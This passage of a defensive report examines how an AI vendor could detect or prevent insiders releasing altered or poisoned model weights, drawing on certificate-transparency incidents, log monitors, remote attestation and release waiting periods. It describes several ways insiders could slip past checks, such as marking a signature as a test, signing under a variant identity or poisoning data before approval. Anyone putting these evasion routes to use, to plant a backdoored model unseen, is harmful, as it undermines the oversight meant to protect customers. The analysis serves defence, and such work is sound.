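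2. Get the reference digest straight from the reviewers who tested the model. They could sign it with a key of their own, so that the release team can't change it on the way. The reviewers must have computed it from the weights they loaded for testing. If they only used the model through an internal service, they would be repeating whatever digest the people running that service gave them.

3. Compare the whole digest. This report shortens digests to four characters, but a co-signer can't. There are only 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations of four characters, so an insider could make small changes to a harmless text file in the release until the overall digest began with 3f9a, which would take a computer seconds. Matching eight characters would take about 4.3 billion attempts, or a little over an hour at a million a second. Matching all 64 is out of reach.

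4. Sign the model's name, version, intended customers and an expiry date along with the digest. Syed and colleagues cite a similar requirement in European payment rules, under which an approval code must be specific to the amount and the payee and becomes invalid if either changes. An approval for one customer's test copy would then be no use for a general release.

5. Hold a record of the training run. It should list the datasets, the settings, the digests of the saved copies and the person who approved each change. The co-signer can then ask why, for instance, someone trained the model for two more days after the last approved copy.

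The first three steps take little effort and could remove the shared release page as a single point of failure, but they introduce another because all five co-signers now rely on the same reference digest. Syed and colleagues tested a comparable weakness in a simulation of their payment system. While the independent source of customers' instructions was uncompromised, the system rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they deliberately compromised that source, malicious requests got through, although a separate spending limit still capped the loss. The test used artificial records, so it shows that the logic works but provides little evidence of how a real company would fare.

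Model weights have no obvious equivalent of a spending limit, apart from restricting how many customers receive a new release at first. A vendor can instead have two teams of reviewers, one from outside the company, load and hash the weights separately, and require their reference digests to match.

These steps would stop a swap after approval as long as at least three of the five co-signers carried them out honestly. Those co-signers would compute the digest b210, which doesn't match the reviewers' 3f9a, and any three co-signers would include at least one who had noticed the mismatch.

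They would also stop most one-customer releases. The group would probably describe b210 as a version of the model for different hardware, and the co-signers would have to refuse any version without its own reference digest. Testing every version thoroughly takes a lot of work. An easier check is for a co-signer to repeat the conversion from the approved weights, as Liu and Tsai did for quantized copies, and see whether the result has the same digest. This can work if the vendor records the conversion settings.

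Weights altered before approval pass the first three steps because the reviewers' own digest is b210. Only the training record gives a co-signer anything to question, and it will help mainly if the group was careless and left a step unexplained or an approval missing. If the group recorded poisoned examples as an ordinary data improvement and a manager approved them, the record will look normal.

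Executives can defeat the check by ordering the co-signers to approve b210 despite the mismatch, or by ordering the reviewers to issue a new reference digest, in which case the co-signers may sign in good faith. Informed approval can't stop people from obeying, but it does mean that either the co-signers or the reviewers will know something is wrong and can refuse or tell a regulator.

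## Whether anyone would notice a bad entry in the log

If insiders persuade or mislead enough co-signers into approving altered weights, a public log can still expose the change, but only if somebody reads the entry and knows it shouldn't be there. Model logs are too new to show how often that happens. Web certificates have gone into public logs since 2013, and people have caught some bad ones within days and overlooked others for more than a year.

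### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission and published them in the logs. Anyone who had the matching private key and could intercept a person's traffic might have posed as Cloudflare's service to devices that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not.

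The timeline in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows that Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for nine to 102 days. Fina issued the longest-lived one on 24 May 2025 and revoked it on 4 September.

Outsiders raised the alarm about the certificates. One posted on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received a report through its vulnerability programme on 2 September and another early the next day, but its staff misjudged both. Zhang (2025) reached the right team with a public message, in *Incident Report*, listing three certificates that were still valid. Fina revoked those three within 20 hours of Cloudflare picking up the message, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

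Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about certificates they didn't order. It listed three failures of its own:

- Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for bare internet addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It hadn't filtered its alerts well enough, and it manages so many names that staff couldn't keep up with checking them by hand.
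- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal model of the certificate system, treats watching a log and tracking a particular name in it as separate steps. Cloudflare was watching logs but not tracking 1.1.1.1 in them.

Cloudflare also called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers generally require proof of logging, but most software that looks up addresses doesn't, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against that software. Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* that the industry's main rulebook for certificate authorities doesn't require logging either. Fina had 33 valid certificates of another type that it never logged, according to its own incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* (Perincic).

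Fina says its staff made the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong address by mistake. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused them, though it couldn't verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the keys.

Fina's auditors missed them too. Its internal audits sampled only certificates that customers had ordered and left out test certificates, as Perincic explains. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) argues that outside auditors should have caught at least one over time. It mentions another authority whose audits were supposed to cover about 3% of certificates. If an auditor drew 3% at random, the chance of picking at least one of the twelve would be about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²). Croatia's regulator later made Fina hire an auditor that had never worked there, and that auditor finished its report in February 2026.

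An AI vendor could easily have the same blind spot. If the people who check the log skip anything marked as a test, an insider can hide the signature on b210 by marking it as a test. To prevent this, the vendor would have to sign real tests under a separate identity and treat every entry under the release identity as a release.

### Symantec, 2015

The logs worked much better against Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it hadn't ordered. Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued it no more than four days earlier. Symantec said that its employees had been testing, and dismissed some of them. Its first review found 23 such test certificates, affecting five organisations. Google then found more by searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec's second review found another 164 for 76 domains, plus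 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After investigators found wider failures in 2017, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and the company sold its certificate business.

*Certificate Transparency* (2026), a short history on a personal blog, attributes the Symantec discoveries to accident. That doesn't fit the 2015 case, which began when Google read the logs. Symantec's account also left out certificates that were public, so the company couldn't control how much outsiders learned.

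Google and Cloudflare each knew which certificates they had ordered and could recognise any they hadn't, but only Google was looking for such certificates.

Zhang had no such list of orders. He could tell something was wrong because Fina had put one of the internet's best-known addresses in the same certificate as names like test1.hr. Within about a day, other readers had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. One reader ran a single search and listed seven more faulty certificates, some for private addresses and some for names with spaces in them. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (December 2025) reported faults at 16 authorities, all of which its author had detected in one week.

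Entries for model weights don't have this kind of visible oddity. A volunteer reading the log might notice that the vendor signed something at three in the morning, but the entries for b210 and 3f9a look alike.

### Monitors that miss entries

Few website owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that even the smallest useful set of logs was growing by about 28 gigabytes a day in 2018. Most owners rely on a monitoring service that reads the logs for them and returns the certificates for their domain names.

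Li and colleagues tested five of these services on 6,000 websites and found that none returned a complete list for every site. For the thousand most popular sites, they pooled the results and calculated the share that each service had left out:

| Service | Certificates missing |
|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% |
| Facebook | 34.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% |
| Google | 52.3% |

In a smaller test, they ordered 102 certificates for their own sites. Four services found all of them within eight hours, while Facebook's still hadn't found 21 of them about four weeks later.

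SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, disputes the figure for his service. Replying to a question about this research that Kimura (2023) posted to a mailing list in *Reliability of Monitors*, he wrote that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results, had counted certificates that no browser would accept, and had never shown him a valid certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a product to defend, but his objections are specific and easy to check. He also criticised how the researchers matched duplicate records, which could have affected their figures for the other services.

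Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, later built a program that sends the same queries to several monitors and compares the answers. A 52-day trial in early 2020 and some follow-up experiments found 14 potential flaws in six services. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as the same site. An attacker who knew this could have hidden a logged certificate from everyone who relied on the service.

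An AI vendor has a simpler task, because it needs to follow only a few signing identities and makes far fewer signatures than there are web certificates. A vendor could also run a public log just for its own models. If the log had 200 entries a year, a customer could read all of them in an afternoon. But insiders could still exploit gaps in the monitor's search, for instance by signing as release-eu@vendor.example when it looks only for release@vendor.example. The monitor should search for every identity at the vendor's domain, and customers' software should accept only the vendor's exact release identity.

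### Who watches Rekor

Sigstore has an on-call team for the public Rekor service, which aims to be available 99.5% of the time. Only the owner of an identity can say whether a signature under it was intended, so Sigstore provides a free program, rekor-monitor, that owners can run themselves. According to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, the program checks that the log has only grown, searches for chosen identities, and reports matches by email or as a GitHub ticket.

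It can also search the separate log of certificates issued by Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. This can help detect insiders who obtain a certificate in the vendor's name but keep the resulting signature out of Rekor, because the certificate would still appear in Fulcio's log without a matching Rekor entry.

In December 2025, Trail of Bits was still preparing rekor-monitor for production use. It described a hosted service, where people could subscribe to alerts, as a possible next step.

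Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that watch Rekor for their own names, but interviews provide some evidence. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in trials. The interviewees said very little about monitoring or witnesses, and only one mentioned the work of watching the log. The researchers hadn't asked specifically about monitoring, so some interviewees may have done it without mentioning it. But many came through contacts in the signing community and probably knew more about these tools than most engineers.

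A vendor that runs the monitor may still send its alerts to the wrong people. Rekor-monitor's standard setup runs from a GitHub repository, and the vendor's release engineers may well administer that repository. If they are the insiders, they can switch the monitor off or close the ticket about b210 as "expected". The alerts need to go to someone the release team can't overrule, and preferably also to someone outside the company.

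*AI Integrity* recommends that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure. Such a team could sign a harmless file under the vendor's release identity and measure how long it takes anyone to ask about it.

### Who holds the reference digest

On the web, the certificate authority signs and the website owner checks the log, and they are usually separate organisations, whereas a model vendor does both jobs. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) advises organisations to compare each signing event with their internal records to check that it was authorised. That works against an outsider with a stolen login, but insiders who can edit the internal records can add b210 to the list of approved releases so that the entry matches.

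The people who check the log therefore need a list of reference digests that the group can't change. Suppose the log shows 41 entries under the vendor's name this year and the list has 40 digests. The extra entry is either a record-keeping mistake or an unauthorised signature, and somebody has to explain it. Checking only that all 40 approved digests are in the log would miss the extra entry.

The vendor's own reviewers are the obvious people to keep the list, because they examined the weights and know about harmless changes. A log entry covers the whole manifest, so correcting a typing error in a configuration file produces a new digest even though the weights haven't changed. Each new digest needs a short explanation that the reviewers can check, or they will have too many alerts to read, as Cloudflare's staff did. But the reviewers work for the vendor, and a manager can reassign them.

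Outside evaluators, such as a government testing institute or a private auditor, can read a public log without the vendor's permission. But to check an entry, an evaluator, like the vendor's reviewers, needs a digest computed from weights it has loaded, which it can't get by querying the model over the internet. It would also have to publish that digest before the release, and its contract would have to let it speak publicly about a mismatch.

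A government buyer can compute the digest of the weights it received, but from this alone it learns only that it has b210. If an evaluator has published the digest 3f9a, the buyer can see that the two differ. It has the staff and bargaining power to demand an explanation, and its questions are harder to ignore than a small customer's.

Ordinary customers can compare digests on a shared web page, but this only exposes a release aimed at a few of them. If the group has sent b210 to everyone, all the digests agree. A release sent to one customer is exposed only if that customer takes part. If 20% of customers post their digests and the group chooses its target without regard to who posts, the chance of exposure is 20%. A group that can see the page would choose a customer who doesn't post.

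### What each could notice, and how soon

| | Vendor's honest reviewers | Evaluator with its own digest | Government buyer | Customers comparing digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap after approval | Yes | Yes | Only with a published reference | Only with a published reference |
| One-customer release | Yes, if every entry needs an explanation | Yes, if it tested every version | Yes, if it is the target and compares | Yes, if the target takes part |
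| Alteration before approval | No | No, if it received the altered weights | No | No |
| Order from leadership | Yes, but they may have orders to stay silent | Yes, if it tested the original weights | Only with a published reference | Only if customers received different weights |

A swap after approval is the quickest to catch. Customers' software won't accept the file until the entry for b210 is in the log, so a reviewer with an independent alert could compare b210 with 3f9a within minutes, and the vendor might stop the release before many customers had downloaded it. If the reviewers check the log once a month, customers could run the altered weights for several weeks. If nobody is assigned to check, the Fina case suggests the swap could go unnoticed for a year or more, and a volunteer is less likely to spot it here.

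The entry for a one-customer release appears just as quickly but is easier to explain away. Reviewers see a second digest, and somebody tells them it is a version for different hardware. If they ask for proof, such as a repeat of the conversion from the approved weights, they can find out the truth that day, but otherwise they may never find out.

For weights altered before approval, the log offers no date by which anyone would notice, because the entry matches everybody's list.

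Whether outsiders would notice an alteration ordered by leadership depends on which version of the weights they saw first. If an outside evaluator has already published the original weights' hash, 3f9a, executives who order a swap can expect questions the same day, and they can't give the evaluator orders. If they order the alteration earlier and submit the altered weights for testing, the evaluator publishes the altered hash, b210, as the reference, and later comparisons against it won't reveal the change.

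### What a log entry gives away

Vendors and their customers have reasons to keep log entries private. In interviews by Kalu and colleagues, six people had concerns about Rekor, and five of them cited privacy. One interviewee's company had avoided Sigstore partly for that reason.

A digest doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody can run a hash function backwards to recover the file. Someone could find a short input like a four-digit code by guessing, but not billions of weights.

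The time of each signature is public, however, so rivals could watch for a burst of signatures before a launch. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could compute its digest and confirm from the log that the copy is genuine. A vendor could hide its launch timing by also signing every trial build, but then the reviewers would have to account for hundreds of entries instead of forty, and b210 would be easier to miss.

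The vendor could avoid the second problem by logging a hash of the digest combined with a long random number, and sending that number to customers with the files. The entry would reveal nothing to anyone without the number, so outside volunteers could no longer compare it with a copy they had found. Evaluators still could if the vendor gave them the number.

Bad entries are harder to spot for classified systems, because a defence ministry may not want anyone to know that it has its own version of a model. The log entry needn't name the customer, but a reader who sees an unfamiliar digest will ask what it is. The vendor will answer that it can't say, and insiders who had signed altered weights would give the same answer. Somebody with a security clearance therefore has to hold the reference digest for that version and confirm that the entry is legitimate.

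Some of these systems are also air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. One interviewee told Kalu and colleagues that a log had little value for such customers if they couldn't check an entry without reaching Rekor. Current signature files contain the inclusion proof, so software can check it offline. But staff at an air-gapped site still won't learn that somebody raised an alarm about b210 last week unless they regularly carry in a list of digests that others have reported.

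### Private logs

A vendor can instead keep a private log that only approved people can read. Red Hat sells a private version of Sigstore and has added Rekor's monitor to it, so an organisation can check its own log for consistency. Only two of the interviewed practitioners had managed to set up a private Sigstore installation. Others complained about poor documentation and the cost of running one.

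Volunteers like Zhang can't come across a strange entry in a private log. If the vendor's staff misjudge the entry, there is no public mailing list where a second person will look at it. If the log's operators are among the insiders and nobody outside keeps a copy of its checkpoints, they could also delete the entry for b210 and rebuild the log without it.

Outside witnesses can prevent that without reading the entries. The checkpoints and consistency proofs they check reveal the log's size but not the contents of any entry. Another AI company, an auditor or a customer's security agency could act as a witness, and so could a public witness network if the log's size isn't secret. The vendor could also publish each week's checkpoint in Rekor, so that an investigator who obtains the private log years later can tell whether anyone has changed it.

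A witness can notice an unexplained signature from the log's size alone. If the vendor's reviewers tell the witness that they have approved 12 releases, and the log then grows from 12 entries to 13, the witness knows that one signature needs explaining. This works only if the reviewers report the count themselves, without going through the release team.

Somebody still has to read the entries and compare them with a reference digest. For a classified model, that could be a cleared team of evaluators in the government that bought it, who would be well placed to spot weights that insiders had altered without the government's knowledge. But if officials in that government had asked for the alteration, the team might be ordered to keep quiet, as might the vendor's own staff. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or the cleared staff of a legislative oversight committee,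 would then also need to check the log against their own copy of the reference digest.

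## Whether unlogged or newly logged weights would be refused

People who read a log can find b210 only if the insiders logged it, and the insiders have no reason to do that unless the machines that load the weights refuse files without proof of logging. A buyer who downloads the weights can make its own machines require that proof. When the vendor hosts the model and customers only send it requests, that check would have to run on the vendor's servers, which the insiders may run.

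### Weights that a buyer downloads

The best evidence on downloads comes from KServe, the serving platform that runs downloaded weights without checking a signature unless the operator sets up a check. Many companies package their programs as container images and use tools that refuse unsigned images. Kliukovkin explains that these tools don't protect KServe's downloads because they approve or refuse a program before the download begins, so they never check the weights. Only KServe's own download component handles every byte of them.

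A model packaged as a container image is easier to check because its digest can appear in the settings that the tools inspect, but for now operators have to configure the tools to look there. Red Hat also ships an add-on that checks model signatures, but it covers only the workloads that an operator has labelled for it.

Kliukovkin has proposed putting the check in the download component, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the idea when he published his measurements. An operator could pin a digest, so that KServe accepts only 3f9a, or name a signer, so that KServe accepts only files with that signer's valid signature. In "enforce" mode, a model that fails the check does not start. A missing signature counts as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete a signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the operator gets a message. Kliukovkin accepts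 this mode only as a temporary step for companies that are switching over.

Hashing the files adds almost no time if KServe does it while downloading them. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 GB, the download took about 37 minutes with or without hashing. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards raised the total to about 57 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

The signer option doesn't necessarily require a log entry, because the proposal also accepts signatures made with an ordinary key or certificate, which air-gapped sites need. To refuse unlogged weights, the buyer has to accept only logged signatures from the vendor's exact release identity. The buyer's rules should also name the model and version. Otherwise, Kliukovkin notes, anything the vendor ever signed would pass, including an old release that an attacker has put back.

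Pinning is stricter, because a buyer who pins the digest 3f9a will refuse b210 even if all five co-signers have signed it and the log contains it. But the insiders may control the vendor's download page, so it is safer to get the digest from an outside evaluator. Pinning the vendor's digest does little for people who run quantized copies. Liu and Tsai found that they usually can't trace these copies back to the signed weights.

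Somebody could also change the files between the check and loading. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPUs that will run the model. This would narrow the gap and avoid the several minutes that a CPU can take to hash 100 GB. The full design, which includes proof from the hardware that the check took place, depends on newer Intel technology.

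Kliukovkin's design assumes that whoever operates the servers is honest. That is reasonable for a bank that runs another company's model and is worried about that company's staff, but not when the vendor hosts the model itself, because an insider who operates the servers can switch off the check.

### What a customer can learn about the vendor's servers

A customer of a hosted model doesn't have the weights file, but may be able to use remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. As the machine starts, its processor hashes the boot program, the operating system and the settings, and signs the result with a key rooted in the manufacturer's hardware. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published values. The statement also covers the machine's public key, which the customer's software uses to encrypt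 requests so that a different machine can't read them.

Most hosted AI services don't offer this. According to Converge Digest, Apple sorted cloud AI services into four levels in 2026. At level 0, the traditional kind, customers rely largely on the operator's policies. Publicly verifiable evidence about the running software begins at level 2.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the fullest working example of a service whose users' devices refuse unlogged software. iPhones, iPads and Macs use it for AI requests too demanding for the device. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish an append-only log of the hashes of all code that runs on PCC. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested hashes match a release in that log. If an Apple engineer put unlogged software on a server, devices would not send it requests.

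PCC also makes it hard to single out one user. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address, and the part of each request that Apple's routing machines can read doesn't identify the user. Insiders who controlled a single server would therefore struggle to steer a chosen person's requests to it. An AI vendor would find it difficult to give the same protection to a business customer with its own account and perhaps its own dedicated servers.

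Apple designed PCC to protect users' data, and its public descriptions of PCC don't establish that the log covers model weights. Apple promises to log code, including the operating system, applications and other executable files. It separately promises that model files have the same protection against tampering on the server as the code. This makes it hard to change weights already in place, but it doesn't commit Apple to publishing their digest.

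Apple's security guide for PCC has a topic called "Runtime Configuration and Assets". In the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, the topic's summary mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage how a server behaves after it starts. It is unclear from the summary whether the weights are among these assets or whether the log includes their digests, so the summary doesn't show that a phone would refuse a server running b210.

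Outside researchers can examine PCC's software much more closely than its models. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac, but AI requests there run on "demonstration models". Researchers can't test the production weights and record a reference digest for them.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to judge the production model by its answers. They opened PCC's private interface on a Mac and asked the model standard test questions. The model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though Apple had announced a new one in January. Such tests can reveal a change of model but would probably miss a narrow alteration.

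They also found that the servers didn't always behave as the published source code suggested. The code checks the signatures of the tokens that let devices use PCC, but the servers accepted tokens with blank signatures, so the check seems to be switched off. Researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and get identical files, so they can't confirm that the source matches what is in the log.

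### Who vouches for the hardware

Customers who rely on attestation also rely on whoever controls the attestation keys. The security firm Trail of Bits argued in its 2024 review, *PCC*, that attestation gave users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned those keys. *OpenPcc* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that outsiders could not independently check whether Apple insiders had compromised the system. It also presents a prototype whose attestations come from Intel and NVIDIA hardware, which the service's operator doesn't control. With a small Llama model, the prototype's own checks added less than 10% to GPU time per request.

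In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors, with Google's Titan security chip. Attestation for the most sensitive components now relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the system, so insiders can't secretly add a tampered one. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year.

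An Apple insider who wants to fake an attestation on the Google machines now has to defeat another company's hardware as well. But Apple alone still approves the software. Phones accept any release that Apple has approved and logged, so insiders who could get a bad release approved and logged wouldn't need to fake an attestation.

Physical access is another weakness. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, researchers in 2025 broke the protections of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware with less than $1,000 of equipment. An insider at a vendor that owns its data centres may be able to reach the machines and try to extract the keys that make attestations believable. Running the service in another company's building makes this harder. Apple also has outside checks on how it sets up PCC machines, including an Ernst & Young examination of its claims about those controls for the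 year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

### A host that publishes digests of its weights

Ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights because the processor hashes what the machine loads at startup, and the machine reads the weights from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, describes a way around this. It divides the weight files into 4,096-byte blocks, builds a tree of hashes like the one in a transparency log, and puts the root hash in the startup settings, which the processor hashes. Whenever the model server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. The attestation therefore covers weights that the machine hasn't loaded yet.

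This method also catches changes made to a file between an initial check and its use, because it checks the data at every read. The hashes make the files about 0.8% larger, since each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash. Loading takes about 80% longer on fast drives, but the model runs at full speed once the weights are in the graphics chip's memory.

Tinfoil publishes the root hash for each model. Anyone can download the same open model, recompute the hash and compare the two. The root hash differs from the digest in the publisher's signature even though the weights are the same. With private weights, customers can tell only that the model hasn't changed since they last checked. Insiders who had used b210 from the start would pass that test.

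Tinfoil said in February 2026 that it had seen no other hosting company offer this. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has an encrypted hosting service with attestation, but Cohere lists its components as the firmware, the operating system's core, the inference workload and the container policy, and does not mention weights separately. No leading AI developer appears to publish digests of the weights behind its own hosted models.

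According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, a program called the router passes a customer's request to a model server only if the server's attestation matches the latest release for that model, with proof that the release is in Sigstore's public log. The documentation describes no delay before the router accepts a new release. An insider who could publish a release with altered weights would leave a public record, but customers might be using those weights within minutes.

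### Making new weights wait

A waiting period could turn detection into prevention. The machine that loads the weights would accept a digest only if two conditions held:

- The digest has been in the log for at least D days.
- No authorised objector has posted an objection to it.

The insiders could still sign and log b210, but nobody would run it if an objection reached the machines in time. The time to notice the entry plus the time for an objection to take effect must be less than D.

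The wait must begin when the entry appears in the log, as recorded by outside witnesses. If it began at the time of signing, insiders could collect signatures in private and log them after the wait was over, much as Drift's attackers held approvals until they were ready. The machine must also refuse new weights when it can't get an up-to-date list of objections, because an insider could otherwise cut its connection and let the wait run out.

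Drift had no waiting period. Even a one-day delay might have helped, since the company reacted within hours. But it was reacting to missing money, and might not have noticed a pending change of control.

Certificate logs give mixed evidence on whether a seven-day wait would be long enough. Google found Symantec's false certificate within four days of its issue, which would have left three days to object. But seven of Fina's false certificates stayed valid for more than a week, longer than the wait.

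If an objection takes one day to take effect, about as long as revoking Fina's last certificates took, a seven-day wait leaves six days for someone to notice the entry. The chance of noticing in time depends on how often the reviewers check the log:

| Reviewers check | Stopped if insiders log at a random time | Stopped if they log just after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | Yes |
| Every 5 days | 100% | Yes |
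| Every 7 days | 86% | No |
| Every 30 days | 20% | No |

Insiders probably know the schedule, so the last column is the one to plan for. Automatic alerts would shorten detection time, as long as someone with the reference digest also handles them on weekends and holidays.

The same kind of waiting period could apply to the software that loads the weights, but objectors would need to examine the program itself. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) release to publish the program, so researchers might have nothing to inspect during a seven-day wait.

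### Urgent fixes, objections and exceptions

Waiting is a small burden for a planned release, because the vendor can log the digest as soon as training ends and run its final tests during the wait. However, any late correction produces a new digest and restarts the wait. Competitors can also see from the entry, a week ahead, that a release is coming.

A waiting period is harder to keep when a fix is urgent. If a new model turns out to be dangerous, the vendor can often return to an earlier version that has already completed its wait. If every version has the same fault, the vendor must either take the model offline or skip the wait for the fix.

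Insiders could present b210 as an urgent fix, so skipping the wait should require more approvals than an ordinary release, for example from all five co-signers and someone outside the company. The machines could also treat the new weights as provisional and go back to the previous version if anyone objected within seven days, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. The vendor should also log every exception. If it skips the wait for half its releases, insiders can hold the altered weights until one of those releases.

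The right to object to a release could reasonably be limited to a short list of reviewers, outside evaluators and large customers. If anyone could object, a competitor could block every release, and if only the vendor's reviewers could, executives could order them not to. One objection could pause a release for a few days, and a longer delay could require a second objector or evidence that the digests don't match. A large customer could also refuse the weights on its own machines without delaying anyone else.

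An insider who can update the loading software could disable the rule by setting D to zero, so updates to that software should go through the same log and wait. Buyers who run downloaded weights can enforce this themselves. For a hosted service, the rule has to be part of the attested software, and customers need their own program to check the attestation. With PCC, Apple supplies the software on both the phones and the servers, so its executives could change the rule at both ends.

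### Outside co-signers and the four cases

Outside co-signers need to test the real weights, which vendors don't want to hand over. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room" that could solve this. The vendor loads its weights into a protected machine, the auditor supplies the tests, and both can verify what ran. The weights never leave the machine, and the auditor receives only the results. Tinfoil has worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels policy group. If the machine's attestation included the weights' root hash, the auditor would also get a reference digest without relying on the vendor's release team.

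The table below assumes that buyers download the weights and that their software always checks signatures. Signing requires three of five co-signers, and fewer than three are corrupt except when leadership gives the order. Honest co-signers compute the digest themselves and refuse any version that lacks its own reference digest. In the log-only column, buyers also accept unlogged signatures, so the insiders don't log theirs. In the last two columns, someone outside the group reads the log and has a trustworthy reference digest. In the last column, that person also objects before the wait ends, and executives can't change the rules alone. If nobody reads the log, every "detected" becomes "missed".

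For a hosted service, the results hold only if customers check an attestation that covers the weights. Without one, insiders who control the servers can load b210 without a signature or a log entry, and all four cases are likely to go undetected.

| | Threshold signing | Log alone | Log with enforced checking | All of these, with a waiting period and outside co-signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap after approval | Prevented | Missed | Detected | Prevented |
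| One-customer release | Prevented | Missed | Detected | Prevented |
| Alteration before approval | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Order from leadership | Missed, unless a co-signer refuses or talks | Missed | Detected if an outsider has the original digest, otherwise missed | Prevented if an outside co-signer has the original digest, otherwise missed |
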